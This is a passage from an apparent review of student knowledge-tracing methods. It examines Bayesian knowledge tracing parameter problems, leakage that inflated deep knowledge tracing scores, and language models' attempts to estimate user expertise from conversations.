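This matters once a tutor uses the estimate. When BKT estimated a 95% probability that a student had mastered the skill, slow learners had a 45% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners had a 56% chance. Fitting a separate model to each group did not close the gap. A simple rule that stops practice after three right answers in a row did about as badly, at 47% for slow learners and 58% for fast learners.

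Doroudi and Brunskill also tried a tutor that used the gradual model and stopped when the estimated chance of a right answer reached 95%. Both groups then reached about 96%. This was an easy test, because the same model had generated the answers, but the result suggests that the wrong theory of learning caused the problem.

Real students could also depart from BKT, for example, by learning the shortcuts that Corbett's group found, which worked in the Lisp tutor but not on the test. The tutor's designers may also have defined the skill badly. If "adding fractions" covers both easy sums and sums that need a common denominator, students who can do only the easy ones will appear to slip on the others.

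MacLellan, Liu and Koedinger (2015), in *Accounting for Slipping and Other False Negatives in Logistic Models*, treated high slip values as a sign that a skill's definition needed work. After they refined the skills in one dataset, a model without slip parameters fitted as well as one with them. A slip rate of 0.45 can therefore help identify a poorly defined skill, even though it is useless as a measurement of slipping.

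### Priors, constraints and Bayesian fitting

Beck and Chang's own remedy was Dirichlet priors, which work like imaginary observations added to the real ones. For initial knowledge, they added nine imaginary cases of a child who knew the word and six of a child who didn't, which gives an average of 0.6. They used 2 and 9 for learning and 1 and 15 for slips. For guesses they used 19 and 9, because the speech recogniser accepted so many errors. The imaginary cases matter most for words with few real observations.

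Beck and Chang tested the priors on the Reading Tutor's records of 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who read about 1.95 million words in a school year. They treated each of the 3,532 different words as a separate skill, fitted the models on about half the children, and tested them on the rest. The AUC on the test data was 0.620 with priors and 0.614 without, a detectable but very small improvement.

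Adding priors changed the parameters far more than the predictions, so the AUC difference of 0.006 does not show how much the parameters changed. The number of words with a learning rate of 0.002 or less, at which children would almost never learn them, fell from 918 to zero. The implied number of encounters a child needed to master "Rome" fell from 5,306 to 16.

The priors made such low values unlikely from the start, so the fact that the 918 implausible values disappeared isn't strong evidence that the new ones are right. Beck and Chang's comparison with word frequency is more informative. Children should know common words better when they start using the tutor, and the priors didn't build in this pattern because they were the same for every word. Word frequency explained 16% of the variation in estimated initial knowledge with priors, but only 1% without them.

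Even that check isn't fully independent. Rare words have fewer observations, so the priors pull their initial-knowledge estimates more strongly towards 0.6. If the values for common words tended to lie above 0.6, this pull alone would create some correlation with frequency.

Beck and Chang also fitted both models with EM, which uses whole answer sequences, so the ambiguity of the average curve alone can't explain the 918 strange values. Possible causes include sparse data, a search that stopped at a poor solution, and a model that doesn't suit noisy speech recognition. The priors would help most with sparse data.

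A stricter option is to forbid implausible values altogether. In 2024, Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, started from the requirement that a right answer should never lower the estimate of mastery and a wrong answer should never raise it, even after the learning step. This leads to two main constraints:

G + S ≤ 1

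L₀ > (1 − G)T / (1 − S − G)

The right-hand side of the second constraint is the level the estimate approaches after a long run of wrong answers. This level is above zero because BKT assumes students can learn from every exercise. With the values in the worked example, it is about 0.11.

To test the constraints, Shchepakin and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 300 students answering ten questions, and fitted each dataset with ordinary EM and with a version that enforces the constraints. Ordinary EM produced estimates far from the true values in 20 datasets, and in all 20 the estimates violated at least one constraint. The constrained version produced estimates close to the true values for all 100 datasets.

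They then fitted a single dataset 100 times from different starting values, and ordinary EM again failed 20 times. The starting values therefore probably caused the failures, rather than anything unusual about particular datasets. The constraints are a good way to prevent these failures.

The second constraint is harder to defend in general, because it excludes a class that is new to a topic. Suppose only 1% of students know a skill at the start, and each exercise teaches it to 10% of the rest. A student who answers the first question wrong may have learned from the feedback, so the estimated probability that the student knows the skill should rise from 0.01 to about 0.10, which the constraint forbids.

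Shchepakin and colleagues also rule out zero initial knowledge, arguing that the estimate would then stay at zero forever. This is wrong because the learning step would raise it to T after one exercise. They drew all the true values in their simulations from the region their constraints allow, so the tests couldn't show the harm of excluding other values.

The constraints also don't protect against a wrong theory of learning. The BKT model that Doroudi and Brunskill fitted to slow learners had initial knowledge of 0.123, a learning rate of 0.021, a guess rate of 0.123 and a slip rate of 0.448. These values satisfy both constraints and would also pass a rule that caps guess and slip at 0.5. But the tutor would still declare mastery for students who get more than half their answers wrong.

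Full Bayesian fitting, as in StanBKT, helps with a different problem by showing researchers when several parameter values fit almost equally well. *Tracking student progress in a game-like learning* (Gweon, Lee and colleagues, 2016) used a related approach, repeated random sampling of the parameters, to detect both ambiguous and degenerate fits.

A researcher who uses Bayesian fitting should compare the posterior distribution with the prior. If the two are similar, the estimate mostly reflects the researcher's assumptions rather than the data. Even a narrow posterior doesn't guarantee that the parameter measures what its name suggests. Adding data from more students who learn gradually would narrow the estimated slip rate around a value that has nothing to do with slipping.

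### A forgetting rate that tracked difficulty

Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, tested their own model for this problem, and it failed. The model treats mastery of a topic as a quantity k between 0 and 1 that rises with practice and decays without it:

rate of change of k = a(1 − k) − Λk

Here a is the effect of current practice and Λ is the topic's forgetting rate. Practising harder raises a, with diminishing returns, and practising one topic can raise mastery of another. The model is appealing because each parameter has a natural meaning, so a teacher could in principle see from them which topics students forget fastest and which topics support each other.

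Kostanian and Beklaryan first proved that for two topics, the right practice schedule determines all eight parameters of the model. The schedule needs a period of rest from both topics and periods in which the student practises each topic alone, at varying intensity. The proof doubles as a recipe:

1. During the rest, only forgetting acts, so the decline in mastery gives the forgetting rate. If mastery falls from 0.80 to 0.60 in ten days, Λ is ln(0.80/0.60)/10, or about 0.029 per day.
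2. The student then practises one topic at two intensities. Comparing the gains shows how quickly the returns diminish. One intensity wouldn't be enough, because a strong response to light practice can look the same as a weak response to heavy practice.
3. Any effect on the other topic during this time, after allowing for forgetting, shows how much practice transfers.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 with the other topic gives the remaining values.

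In simulations with such a schedule, the formulas recovered the parameters to within the computer's rounding error. With five topics, for which Kostanian and Beklaryan have no proof, training the model on simulated data identified every link between topics correctly.

The exact recovery assumes that someone can observe mastery itself without error, which nobody can do. When Kostanian and Beklaryan added errors of up to 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, the recovered parameters were off by 18%. With errors of up to 0.05, they were off by a factor of more than 30.

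They then trained the model on real records from 25,000 students of Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform, covering 39 topics. The estimated forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty, meaning that the topics fell in nearly the same order on both measures. A reader could easily conclude that the model had learned that students forget hard topics faster. Knowledge tracing researchers often use correlations like this as evidence that a model's parameters are "interpretable".

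Kostanian and Beklaryan ran several checks on that conclusion:

| What they compared with topic difficulty | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Forgetting rates, answers in their original order (one run) | 0.845 |
| Forgetting rates, each student's answers shuffled | 0.829 |
| Slip rates from ordinary BKT | 0.795 |
| Forgetting rates from simulated answers, every topic forgotten equally fast | 0.72 |
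| Forgetting rates from simulated answers, true rates unrelated to difficulty | 0.69 |

Shuffling the answers is the most informative check. Forgetting happens over time, so a measure of it should depend on when students gave their answers. Putting each student's answers in random order destroyed that information but barely changed the correlation, so the correlation clearly didn't depend on the order. With only 39 topics, the small differences between the first three rows mean little.

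The simulations used the real students' practice schedules with made-up answers. Even when every topic had the same true forgetting rate, the fitted rates varied with topic difficulty. When the true rates varied independently of difficulty, their correlation with the fitted rates was only 0.18. The schedule and the model's structure therefore produce most of the pattern without any real link between forgetting and difficulty. Kostanian and Beklaryan don't explain the remaining difference, between about 0.7 and 0.83.

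The equation shows how this can happen. Under steady practice, gains and losses balance, and mastery settles at

k = a / (a + Λ)

When *a* is 0.12, a forgetting rate of 0.03 gives a mastery level of 0.80, and a rate of 0.08 gives 0.60. If students get more answers wrong on a topic, the model can fit this with a higher forgetting rate, even if no one forgot anything. Kostanian and Beklaryan also calculated each topic's difficulty from its error rate in the same records. Much of the correlation was therefore between the error rate and a parameter that already reflected it.

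The model's separate difficulty parameter for each topic tracked difficulty even more closely, at 0.945. Under steady practice, however, the data can't determine how much of a topic's error rate comes from difficulty and how much from forgetting. The split depends instead on the starting values of the search and any penalty on large parameters. Replacing the 39 forgetting rates with a single shared one left the AUC unchanged at 0.655, so the separate rates didn't improve prediction.

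The Junyi records do show signs of real forgetting. Within topics, students got 75% of answers right after a gap of less than an hour and 59% after more than 30 days. But only 2.4% of answers came after a gap of a day or more, so those answers had little influence on the fit. Giving the model the real times didn't help. The fitted rates correlated with a direct measure of forgetting in each topic at 0.49 with the real times and 0.50 without them.

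The links between topics also agreed poorly with experts' map of prerequisites, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Kostanian and Beklaryan blame the lack of designed practice in ordinary records and suggest scheduling rest periods and isolated practice in real courses. Their last simulation gives reason for caution about that remedy. It included planned rests and two intensities of practice for 5,000 students across 39 topics. With the parameter values they first planned, forgetting had almost no visible effect on which answers were right or wrong, and the fitted rates were about as weakly related to the true ones when the answers were in order as when they were shuffled.

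They then chose values that made forgetting easier to see. After allowing for difficulty, the correlation between fitted and true forgetting rates was now 0.40 with the answers in order and 0.03 with them shuffled, so the shuffle can detect a real forgetting signal. But the true rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.2, while the fitted rates ranged only from 0.044 to 0.073. A good schedule makes forgetting easier to measure, but right-or-wrong answers may still give only a rough ranking of topics.

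### Testing a parameter before trusting its name

Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend at least two checks for anyone who claims that a parameter is interpretable: a shuffle and a comparison with a simple baseline. Both are cheap, since they need only the existing data and a few extra fits. For a forgetting rate, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose something to compare the parameter with, preferably from outside the records used for fitting. A retest a month later is a better reference for forgetting than the error rate in the same exercises.
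2. Fit the model from several starting points and calculate the correlation with the reference each time. Large differences between runs are a bad sign, but agreement proves little. The Junyi forgetting rates were almost identical from run to run.
3. Shuffle the order of each student's answers, keeping every answer attached to its topic. This preserves how often each student got each topic right. Fit the model again and recalculate the correlation.
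4. Calculate the same correlation for a simple baseline, such as BKT's slip rate or each topic's plain error rate.

If the correlation remains after the answers are shuffled, it isn't evidence of forgetting. Nor does it favor the new model if a simple baseline matches it. Shuffling also works as a test of a learning rate, which should fall sharply once early and late answers are mixed. It doesn't work for a parameter such as difficulty, which isn't expected to depend on order.

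Passing both checks doesn't rule out other explanations. If a correlation disappears when the answers are shuffled, it depends on their order, but tiredness or exercises that get harder during a course could also cause that dependence.

A failed shuffle test can also mislead if the data contain too little information about forgetting. A researcher can check this by simulating students with known forgetting rates on the same practice schedule and running the test on them. If shuffling makes no difference even for simulated students who forget, the researcher can't tell from the original records whether the parameter measures forgetting, and needs data with longer gaps between exercises.

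## Checking whether a good prediction score is real

A neural network has no guess or slip rate to inspect, so the case for using one to trace knowledge depends mostly on how well it predicts students' answers. In 2015 a network appeared to predict answers far better than BKT, and researchers spent the next several years working out how much of the improvement was real.

### A network in place of two states

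*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which uses a recurrent neural network, a model that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) keeps one probability per skill, while DKT keeps a list of 200 numbers for the student as a whole, and nobody decides in advance what any of them means.

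After each answer, the network combines the answer x with the previous summary h to make a new summary:

hₜ = tanh(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b)

It then turns the summary into a probability of a right answer for every type of exercise:

yₜ = σ(Wᵧhₜ + c)

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b and c. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

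The input has two places for each exercise type, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, so the 69 types in Piech and colleagues' Khan Academy data make 138 places. If a student gets a square-root exercise wrong, the place for "square roots, wrong" holds a 1 and the others hold 0. The output is 69 probabilities, one for each type. Because all the exercises share one summary, an answer about square roots can change the prediction for graphing a line, which can't happen in BKT.

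The headline results came from a variant called long short-term memory (LSTM), which retains information over many steps more easily:

| Data | AUC, each exercise's average | AUC, BKT | AUC, DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| ASSISTments | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The best earlier result on the ASSISTments records was 0.69, so Piech and colleagues reported a gain of 25%.

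Such a model can overfit, which means learning quirks of the training records that don't carry over to new ones. For 50 skills, DKT has about 250,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 200 for BKT. Piech and colleagues used the usual check for overfitting. They trained the model on four-fifths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with a different fifth held out each time. This procedure can't detect a flaw that the training and test records share.

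### Where the advantage over BKT came from

The ASSISTments file had such a flaw. It contains one row per skill, so a student's single answer to a question that needs two skills appears in two consecutive rows. *Back to the basics* (Wilson, Karklin and colleagues, 2016) found that these duplicates made up about 25% of the rows. A network that processes all skills together sees the answer in the first row and then "predicts" it in the second. Wilson and colleagues reproduced the AUC of 0.86 with the duplicates left in, but DKT's advantage disappeared when they removed them.

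A rough calculation shows that 25% is enough to have this effect. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.75 on fresh answers and recognises every copy, so it ranks copied right answers at the top and copied wrong ones at the bottom. It can then misrank a right-wrong pair only if neither answer is a copy. If copies are equally common among right and wrong answers, 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of pairs contain no copy. The model misranks a quarter of those, so its AUC rises to 1 − 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.86. A real network wouldn't recognise every copy, so the exact match with the published figure is partly luck.

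Wilson and colleagues compared DKT with item response theory, a much older approach that predicts an answer from the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Variants of item response theory did as well as DKT or better on three datasets. The comparison somewhat favoured the older approach, because DKT was too slow to train on individual questions in the two larger datasets and used broader labels instead. The best variant also used information about which questions belonged together.

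Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, found that the BKT baseline in the comparison with DKT was too low. On ASSISTments, their ordinary BKT had an AUC of 0.73, not 0.67. They could get close to 0.67 by calculating a separate AUC for each skill and averaging, whereas the DKT code pooled all the predictions. Averaging removes the credit for knowing which skills are harder and gives a rare skill as much weight as a common one. But treating all exercises as one skill also gave a figure near 0.67, so the cause of the low baseline isn't certain.

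They then gave BKT some of the information that DKT could already use:

- A forgetting rate raised the AUC to 0.83. It makes the model depend more on recent answers, which helps if, for example, a distracted student gets several exercises wrong in a row.
- An overall ability for each student, which raises the guess rate and lowers the slip rate, helped about as much. Students who did well on their first few skills tended to do well on the next one (a correlation of 0.39), and ordinary BKT can't use this.
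- Combining both with a method for regrouping exercises into skills brought no further gain on ASSISTments, which puzzled Khajah and colleagues.

They estimated that the low baseline accounted for about 32% of the reported gap and the lack of forgetting for another 51%. On records from a Spanish course, the fully extended BKT scored 0.846 and DKT scored 0.836. On records from an engineering course, the extended BKT scored 0.75 and DKT scored 0.76.

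These percentages are hard to combine with Wilson and colleagues' finding because Khajah and colleagues used the original split of the ASSISTments records and took 0.86 as the score to match, although duplicates had probably inflated it. BKT itself can't copy an answer from one skill's row to another's, but a version with a shared ability might benefit a little from counting the same answer twice. According to both reanalyses, the 25% gain was mostly an artefact of the comparison, but they don't establish exactly how much of the gain was real.

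A third reanalysis from 2016, by Xiong and colleagues, also found duplicate rows and a smaller advantage for DKT. Gervet, Schneider and colleagues reviewed this dispute in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (2020). They object that Xiong's group used weak baselines and that the other two groups each tested only one rival to DKT, on different datasets. They therefore ran three families of models on the same nine datasets.

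DKT came first on five datasets and logistic regression on four. The logistic regression model is a weighted sum of the student's ability, the question's difficulty, how easy each skill is, and the logarithms of the student's earlier counts of right and wrong answers, both overall and on the skills in question. Logistic regression did best on datasets of moderate size and on those with very many answers per student, while DKT did best on large datasets and where precise timing mattered. Extended BKT did worse than both, and took days to train on large datasets when the others took under two minutes.

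So the network had a real advantage, but only on some kinds of data. A newer BKT in Khajah's *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* trains much faster and comes within 0.04 AUC of the best models on seven of eight datasets. A tutor's designer might well accept the lower AUC to get parameters a teacher can read, provided the parameters pass the checks in the previous section.

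### Three rows with one answer

Deleting duplicate rows also deletes information about which skills a question needs. Many later networks keep that information by expanding each question into one row per skill, which brings the problem back. Researchers call this problem label leakage because the model's inputs contain information about the answer it has to predict.

Suppose a question requires a student to find a common denominator, add two fractions and simplify the result, and the student gets it wrong.

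1. The software writes three rows, one for each skill, and marks all three "wrong".
2. The model predicts the first row from the student's earlier questions, which is a fair test.
3. Before predicting the second row, the model receives the first row and its mark. Both rows come from the same answer, so copying the mark always gives the right prediction.
4. The same happens with the third row.
5. The evaluation counts three predictions, although two of them required no knowledge of the student.

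With the same assumptions as before, an AUC of 0.75 on fresh answers would rise to 0.97 if every question had three rows. That increase would disappear in a live tutor, where the student hasn't answered yet and there is no mark to copy.

The model can infer which rows belong together without being given a flag. *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (Badran and Preisach, 2025) points out that two rows are at least as likely to have the same mark as they are to come from the same question. If "simplify" nearly always follows "add fractions" within one question, a network can learn from the skill names alone when to copy the previous row's mark.

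Researchers can avoid this in the final test by predicting each skill separately from the history before the question and averaging the results. That takes longer because the model has to run once for every skill, so researchers often use the leaky method while choosing between versions of a model, and may pick the version that copies best.

To isolate the effect, Badran and Preisach altered a copy of the ASSISTments records by replacing every skill with two near-identical ones. The students, questions and answers stayed the same. During training, DKT's scores under the leaky method were higher on the altered records than on the originals, by an abnormal margin. In the leak-free test, its AUC was 0.63 on the altered records and 0.70 on the originals.

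They fix this by replacing the mark with a neutral "mask" label in every row except the question's last. In the fractions example, the model's input shows that the question involved a common denominator and addition, but the model receives the wrong mark only after it has made all three predictions. The same rule applies in training and in use. All the scores below come from leak-free tests. AKT, a later network, uses attention to draw directly on particular earlier answers instead of relying on a running summary.

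| Dataset | Skills per question | DKT | DKT, masked | AKT | AKT, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 1.20 | 0.699 | 0.719 | 0.733 | 0.754 |
| Algebra 2005 | 1.35 | 0.807 | 0.818 | 0.759 | 0.828 |
| Riiid 2020 | 2.29 | 0.596 | 0.657 | 0.614 | 0.741 |
| ASSISTments, doubled skills | 2.39 | 0.631 | 0.716 | 0.636 | 0.755 |
| Duolingo 2018 | 2.70 | 0.652 | 0.868 | 0.702 | 0.881 |

The differences in this table show how much leaky training worsens a model's predictions once there is nothing left to copy, not how much it inflates the score. For DKT on the Duolingo records, where each word piece counts as a skill, the difference was 0.22 AUC.

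The best available measure of the inflation is the difference between the 0.86 from 2015 and the 0.70 that Badran and Preisach measured for the same kind of network on the same ASSISTments collection. That difference, 0.16, is only a rough guide, because Badran and Preisach also scored whole questions instead of rows and limited each student's history to 150 questions. It is still nearly as large as the whole gap that Piech and colleagues reported between DKT and BKT.

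Badran and Preisach slightly overstate their result when they say that masking consistently performs best among the remedies they tried. On Duolingo, DKT scored 0.879 with each question's skills averaged into a single input, and 0.868 with masking. But AKT scored only 0.768 with averaging on the same data, so masking does look like the safer choice.

### A score that stands out too far

*An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 neural models on three datasets. ATKT, a 2021 model that uses adversarial training (training on deliberately distorted inputs), scored 0.807 on the ASSIST2015 dataset. The other 14 models scored between 0.701 and 0.728, including ATKTFix, a corrected version of ATKT, which scored 0.721.

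Those scores alone can't show what the correction changed. Leakage would explain the pattern, but not the kind described above, because each question in this version of ASSIST2015 counts as a single skill. The original may have used information from later in the student's record.

You can test any model for this directly by flipping the answer to be predicted and every later answer in a student's record, then running the model again. If the prediction changes, the model is using information that a tutor wouldn't have.

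The size of the drop also varied by dataset. On NIPS Task 3/4, a set of records from a 2020 education competition, ATKT scored 0.778 and the corrected version 0.760, so the two scores alone would not look odd to a reader. On Algebra 2005, the original scored 0.837, the highest of all the models, while the corrected version scored 0.784. However, Jiang and colleagues tested both versions on only about 60% of the Algebra 2005 answers they used for the other models, so the original's first place means little.

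### Scores in 2026

On NIPS Task 3/4, the best models in Jiang and colleagues' comparison have an AUC of about 0.80, and DKT has 0.77. The model with the highest AUC, simpleKT, predicts 73.1% of answers correctly and DKT predicts 70.1%, so a decade of work has added about three correct predictions per hundred. On ASSIST2015 it has added no measurable improvement, since DKT scores 0.727 and AKT 0.726, and the highest-scoring model apart from ATKT is a 2018 refinement of DKT.

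A reader might conclude that the remaining errors are noise that no model could predict. Jiang and colleagues tested this by sorting the predictions by difficulty. They first ran a simple statistical predictor that looks for patterns in a student's previous answers. They then measured the uncertainty of each of its predictions as entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of a right answer. Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.29 bits when p is 0.95.

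A test on artificial data showed that this measure reflects more than the share of right answers. In one set of sequences, each answer was decided by a coin flip, and in the other, each answer repeated the previous one 95% of the time. About half the answers were right in both sets, but the average entropy was 0.99 bits for the coin flips and 0.32 bits for the repeating answers.

On the real data, they added a neural network to the simple predictor and measured how much accuracy improved at each level of uncertainty:

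| Entropy of the simple prediction | Accuracy gain, NIPS Task 3/4 | Accuracy gain, Algebra 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.3 points | 0.0 points |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.6 points | 0.0 points |
| 0.6–0.8 | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.8–1.0 | 8.9 points | 2.8 points |

The top level holds about 75% of the NIPS answers and accounts for roughly 96% of the total gain there. So the answers that the simple method found hardest aren't all noise, and a better model could still predict them better.

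Part of the pattern is unavoidable, though. At the lowest level, the simple predictor is at least 97% sure of the outcome, so if it is well calibrated, a better model can barely improve on it. The top level also covers every prediction between about 24% and 76%, which is too wide a range to be a special group of hard cases. But Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with five groups of equal size and with a different reference model, and the largest gains still came from the uncertain cases.

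The breakdown is probably more useful for finding bad questions. If a question's outcomes stay unpredictable even given the student's history, students may be guessing or the wording may be ambiguous. A model that appears to improve mainly on such questions needs rechecking, especially if its accuracy rises but its Brier score doesn't improve.

### A checklist for a prediction score

Most of the errors in this history are easy to check for:

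1. Split the data by student. If researchers split individual answers at random, the model may train on a student's later answers and then predict the earlier ones. The choice of settings needs its own students too. Wilson and colleagues set aside 20% for this.
2. Remove duplicates. Counting the rows for each recorded answer takes minutes and would have exposed the problem in the ASSISTments file.
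3. Mask shared answers during training, model selection and the final test. A leak-free final test alone doesn't repair a model that has learned to copy.
4. Include a simple baseline and score it with the same code. Logistic regression on counts of earlier answers is a demanding one. An even simpler rule, which Wilson and colleagues used to study their data, predicts a right answer if the student got at least half of the last few questions right.
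5. Report calibration. Gervet and colleagues found that the best models' probabilities were severely biased on some datasets.
6. Repeat the comparison on another platform. The winner changed from dataset to dataset in both Gervet and colleagues' and Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, so a lead on one is weak evidence about the next.

A language model can do the same task if it receives a student's record as text and gives a probability for the next answer, but its score needs two further checks. The ASSISTments records have been public for more than a decade and may be in the model's training data, so testing on new records is safest. The model may also base its prediction on the question's wording, which can suggest that most students would get it wrong, without using the record. This can be tested by giving the model a different student's record, which should make its predictions worse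 if it was using the original one.

### Why a real score can still miss the student's knowledge

Piech and colleagues suggested that continuous assessment of this kind would make formal tests unnecessary. Passing the whole checklist wouldn't justify dropping those tests, because it would show only that a model predicts answers inside the tutor.

DKT gives the probability of a right answer on each exercise but doesn't estimate whether a student knows a skill, so anyone who wants that estimate has to construct it. Scruggs and colleagues averaged the predictions, as they did for BKT. They used a modified version of DKT because the original's predictions sometimes fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one.

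The training method helps explain this behaviour. After each answer, the network produces a probability for each of the 69 exercise types, but training checks only the one for the exercise the student does next. The AUC also uses only that prediction, whereas a tutor choosing the next exercise needs all 69. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems*, report that DKT predicts recorded answers quite accurately but often gives inconsistent predictions for skills when a tutor uses it live. They also suspect the training objective is a cause.

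Even perfect predictions of a student's answers could leave it unclear what the student knows. Suppose one student has stopped paying attention and another has never learned to add fractions. Both are likely to get the next exercise wrong, and a model may be right to give each a 20% chance of success. That prediction doesn't show that the first student needs a break while the second needs a lesson. A test on another day, outside the tutoring system, would probably tell them apart.

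## Estimating expertise from ordinary conversation

A tutoring program can estimate what a user knows from exercises it chose, an answer key and recorded marks, but a chatbot usually has none of these. The user picks the topic, asks more questions than they answer, and may never bring up the subject on which the system most needs evidence.

Wording can make people seem less or more expert than they are. Someone who asks for "a good camera for birds" could be a beginner or a professional in a hurry, and a student can copy "multilevel queue scheduling" from lecture notes without understanding it. People who write a lot, or who find writing in English easy, also leave more evidence, and a system can mistake the amount of evidence for knowledge.

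### What people's wording reveals

Kostric and colleagues designed their shopping study, RecQuest, to reveal how much participants knew about a product. People who shop freely tend to talk about features they already understand, so the researchers gave each of the 515 participants a story instead. In one, the shopper has volunteered to photograph distant birds from uneven trails. The participant had up to 15 minutes to find the one matching camera by talking to an assistant, and earned a £1 bonus for finding it. The story implied five or ten requirements without naming the features, so it helped to know, for instance, that distant birds call for a long optical zoom.

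Participants between the bottom fifth (novices) and the top fifth (experts) on the knowledge test counted as intermediate.

Experts mentioned an average of 9.0 specific features per conversation, and novices 6.8. Kostric and colleagues see this as strong support for the idea that experts talk about features while novices talk about what they want to do. But experts also described intended uses more often, and they wrote more overall. Experts averaged about 10.7 messages of 17.3 words each, or roughly 185 words, while novices averaged 9.9 messages of 14.0 words, or roughly 138. Both groups therefore mentioned about 4.9 features per 100 words.

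Most of the difference is therefore in length. Kostric and colleagues name verbosity as a possible confounder, along with language proficiency and personality.

### Guessing a level from the transcript

They then had language models read the transcripts and label each user a novice, intermediate or expert, using three sets of instructions:

- Holistic: read the whole conversation and give one estimate.
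- Incremental: update the estimate after each message. It could rise or stay the same but never fall, so one borrowed technical term could raise it for good.
- Evidence-based: first list the technical phrases that the user introduced, then base the estimate on them.

The models were GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, each with and without three worked examples. Every cell below gives accuracy, then macro-F1.

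| Instructions | GPT-4.1 mini, no examples | GPT-4.1 mini, examples | Llama 3.3, no examples | Llama 3.3, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.38, 0.36 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.49, 0.36 |
| Incremental | 0.36, 0.33 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.36, 0.35 | 0.49, 0.36 |
| Evidence-based | 0.34, 0.32 | 0.42, 0.38 | 0.42, 0.38 | 0.21, 0.15 |

Kostric and colleagues also trained two smaller models on 310 of the conversations and tested them on the other 205. ModernBERT had the highest accuracy of all, 0.52, with a macro-F1 of 0.35. Llama 3 8B was almost as accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.29.

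If the bottom and top fifths of users are novices and experts, about 60% are intermediate. A system that ignored the conversation and always answered "intermediate" would then be about 60% accurate, which is better than every method in the study. The share of intermediate users in the test conversations may have been lower, since ModernBERT called most people intermediate and was right only 52% of the time. But even if the share was 50%, no method clearly did better than always answering "intermediate".

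The best method had a macro-F1 score of 0.38. Always answering "intermediate" would score 0.25, and guessing at random in proportion to the group sizes would score 0.33. The 205 people included only about 40 novices and 40 experts, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.33 could easily be luck.

The task itself may explain part of the problem. The instructions defined an expert as someone who uses technical knowledge independently, but the labels ranked participants against each other. A model that followed its instructions correctly could therefore lose a point for rating someone in the top fifth of a poorly informed group as intermediate. The models also had to pick one of the three levels even when a conversation contained no useful evidence.

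### Self-ratings as ground truth

Asking people how much they know would be much easier, but self-ratings in RecQuest matched test scores poorly. People who rated themselves experts found the right product 36.4% of the time, compared with 44.4% for self-rated novices. When people were grouped by test score instead, experts did better, at 40.4% compared with 35.9% for novices. Kostric and colleagues attribute the reversal to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves.

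The weak correlation with the test is a better reason to distrust the self-ratings than the success rates are. The test-based groups had only about 100 people each, so the gap of 4.5 percentage points between them means very little. The eight-point gap between the self-rated groups is more suggestive but could still be chance. Success also depended on more than knowledge, because the assistant had access to the hidden product's identity and steered people towards it.

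Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, found a closer match between self-ratings and test results. Their 40 students spent 25 minutes with a chatbot on each of three topics, in chemistry, computer science and business, and then took a nine-question quiz. Self-described novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 points depending on the topic, while those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7. These scores include whatever the students had learned during the chatbot sessions.

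The two results are compatible. Every student did all three tasks but had usually studied only one of the subjects, so the self-ratings were mostly used to distinguish chemists from people who had never studied chemistry. Self-ratings are probably good enough for that, but not for RecQuest's task of distinguishing ordinary shoppers from slightly better-informed ones.

### Whether more data about a person helps

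A longer record might give a better estimate than a single shopping conversation. Watanabe and Ishimaru had 27,188 Slack messages, written by 43 people over more than seven years. The 27 people who rated their own knowledge had each written between 3 and 10,819 messages.

Having more messages from a person improved the estimates surprisingly little. Errors tended to be large for people who had written almost nothing, but above that level they did not fall steadily as people wrote more, and estimates for some heavy users were worse than those for moderate users. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that many workplace messages are acknowledgements, small talk or scheduling, which contain little evidence of expertise.

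Their method may also have wasted evidence. The models graded each term separately in each channel, from 0 for "insufficient evidence" to 2 for "known", and the software averaged the grades across channels. Suppose an engineer explains a tool in detail in one channel and only mentions it in another. The grades of 2 and 0 would average to 1, although the second channel contains no evidence that the engineer doesn't know the tool. An active person posts in more channels, so extra messages could make the estimate worse.

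| Model | Average error, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 |
| o3 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.4 |

GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4o, and the smaller Gemini and Claude models did slightly better than the larger ones. General ability therefore probably did not limit the estimates.

The models compare no better with always answering 50 when judged by root-mean-square error, which penalises large errors more heavily. If self-ratings were spread evenly, always answering 50 would give an error of 28.9, against 28.5 for the best model. Participants also rated only terms that the models had extracted from the messages, so the study didn't measure how much knowledge the models missed altogether.

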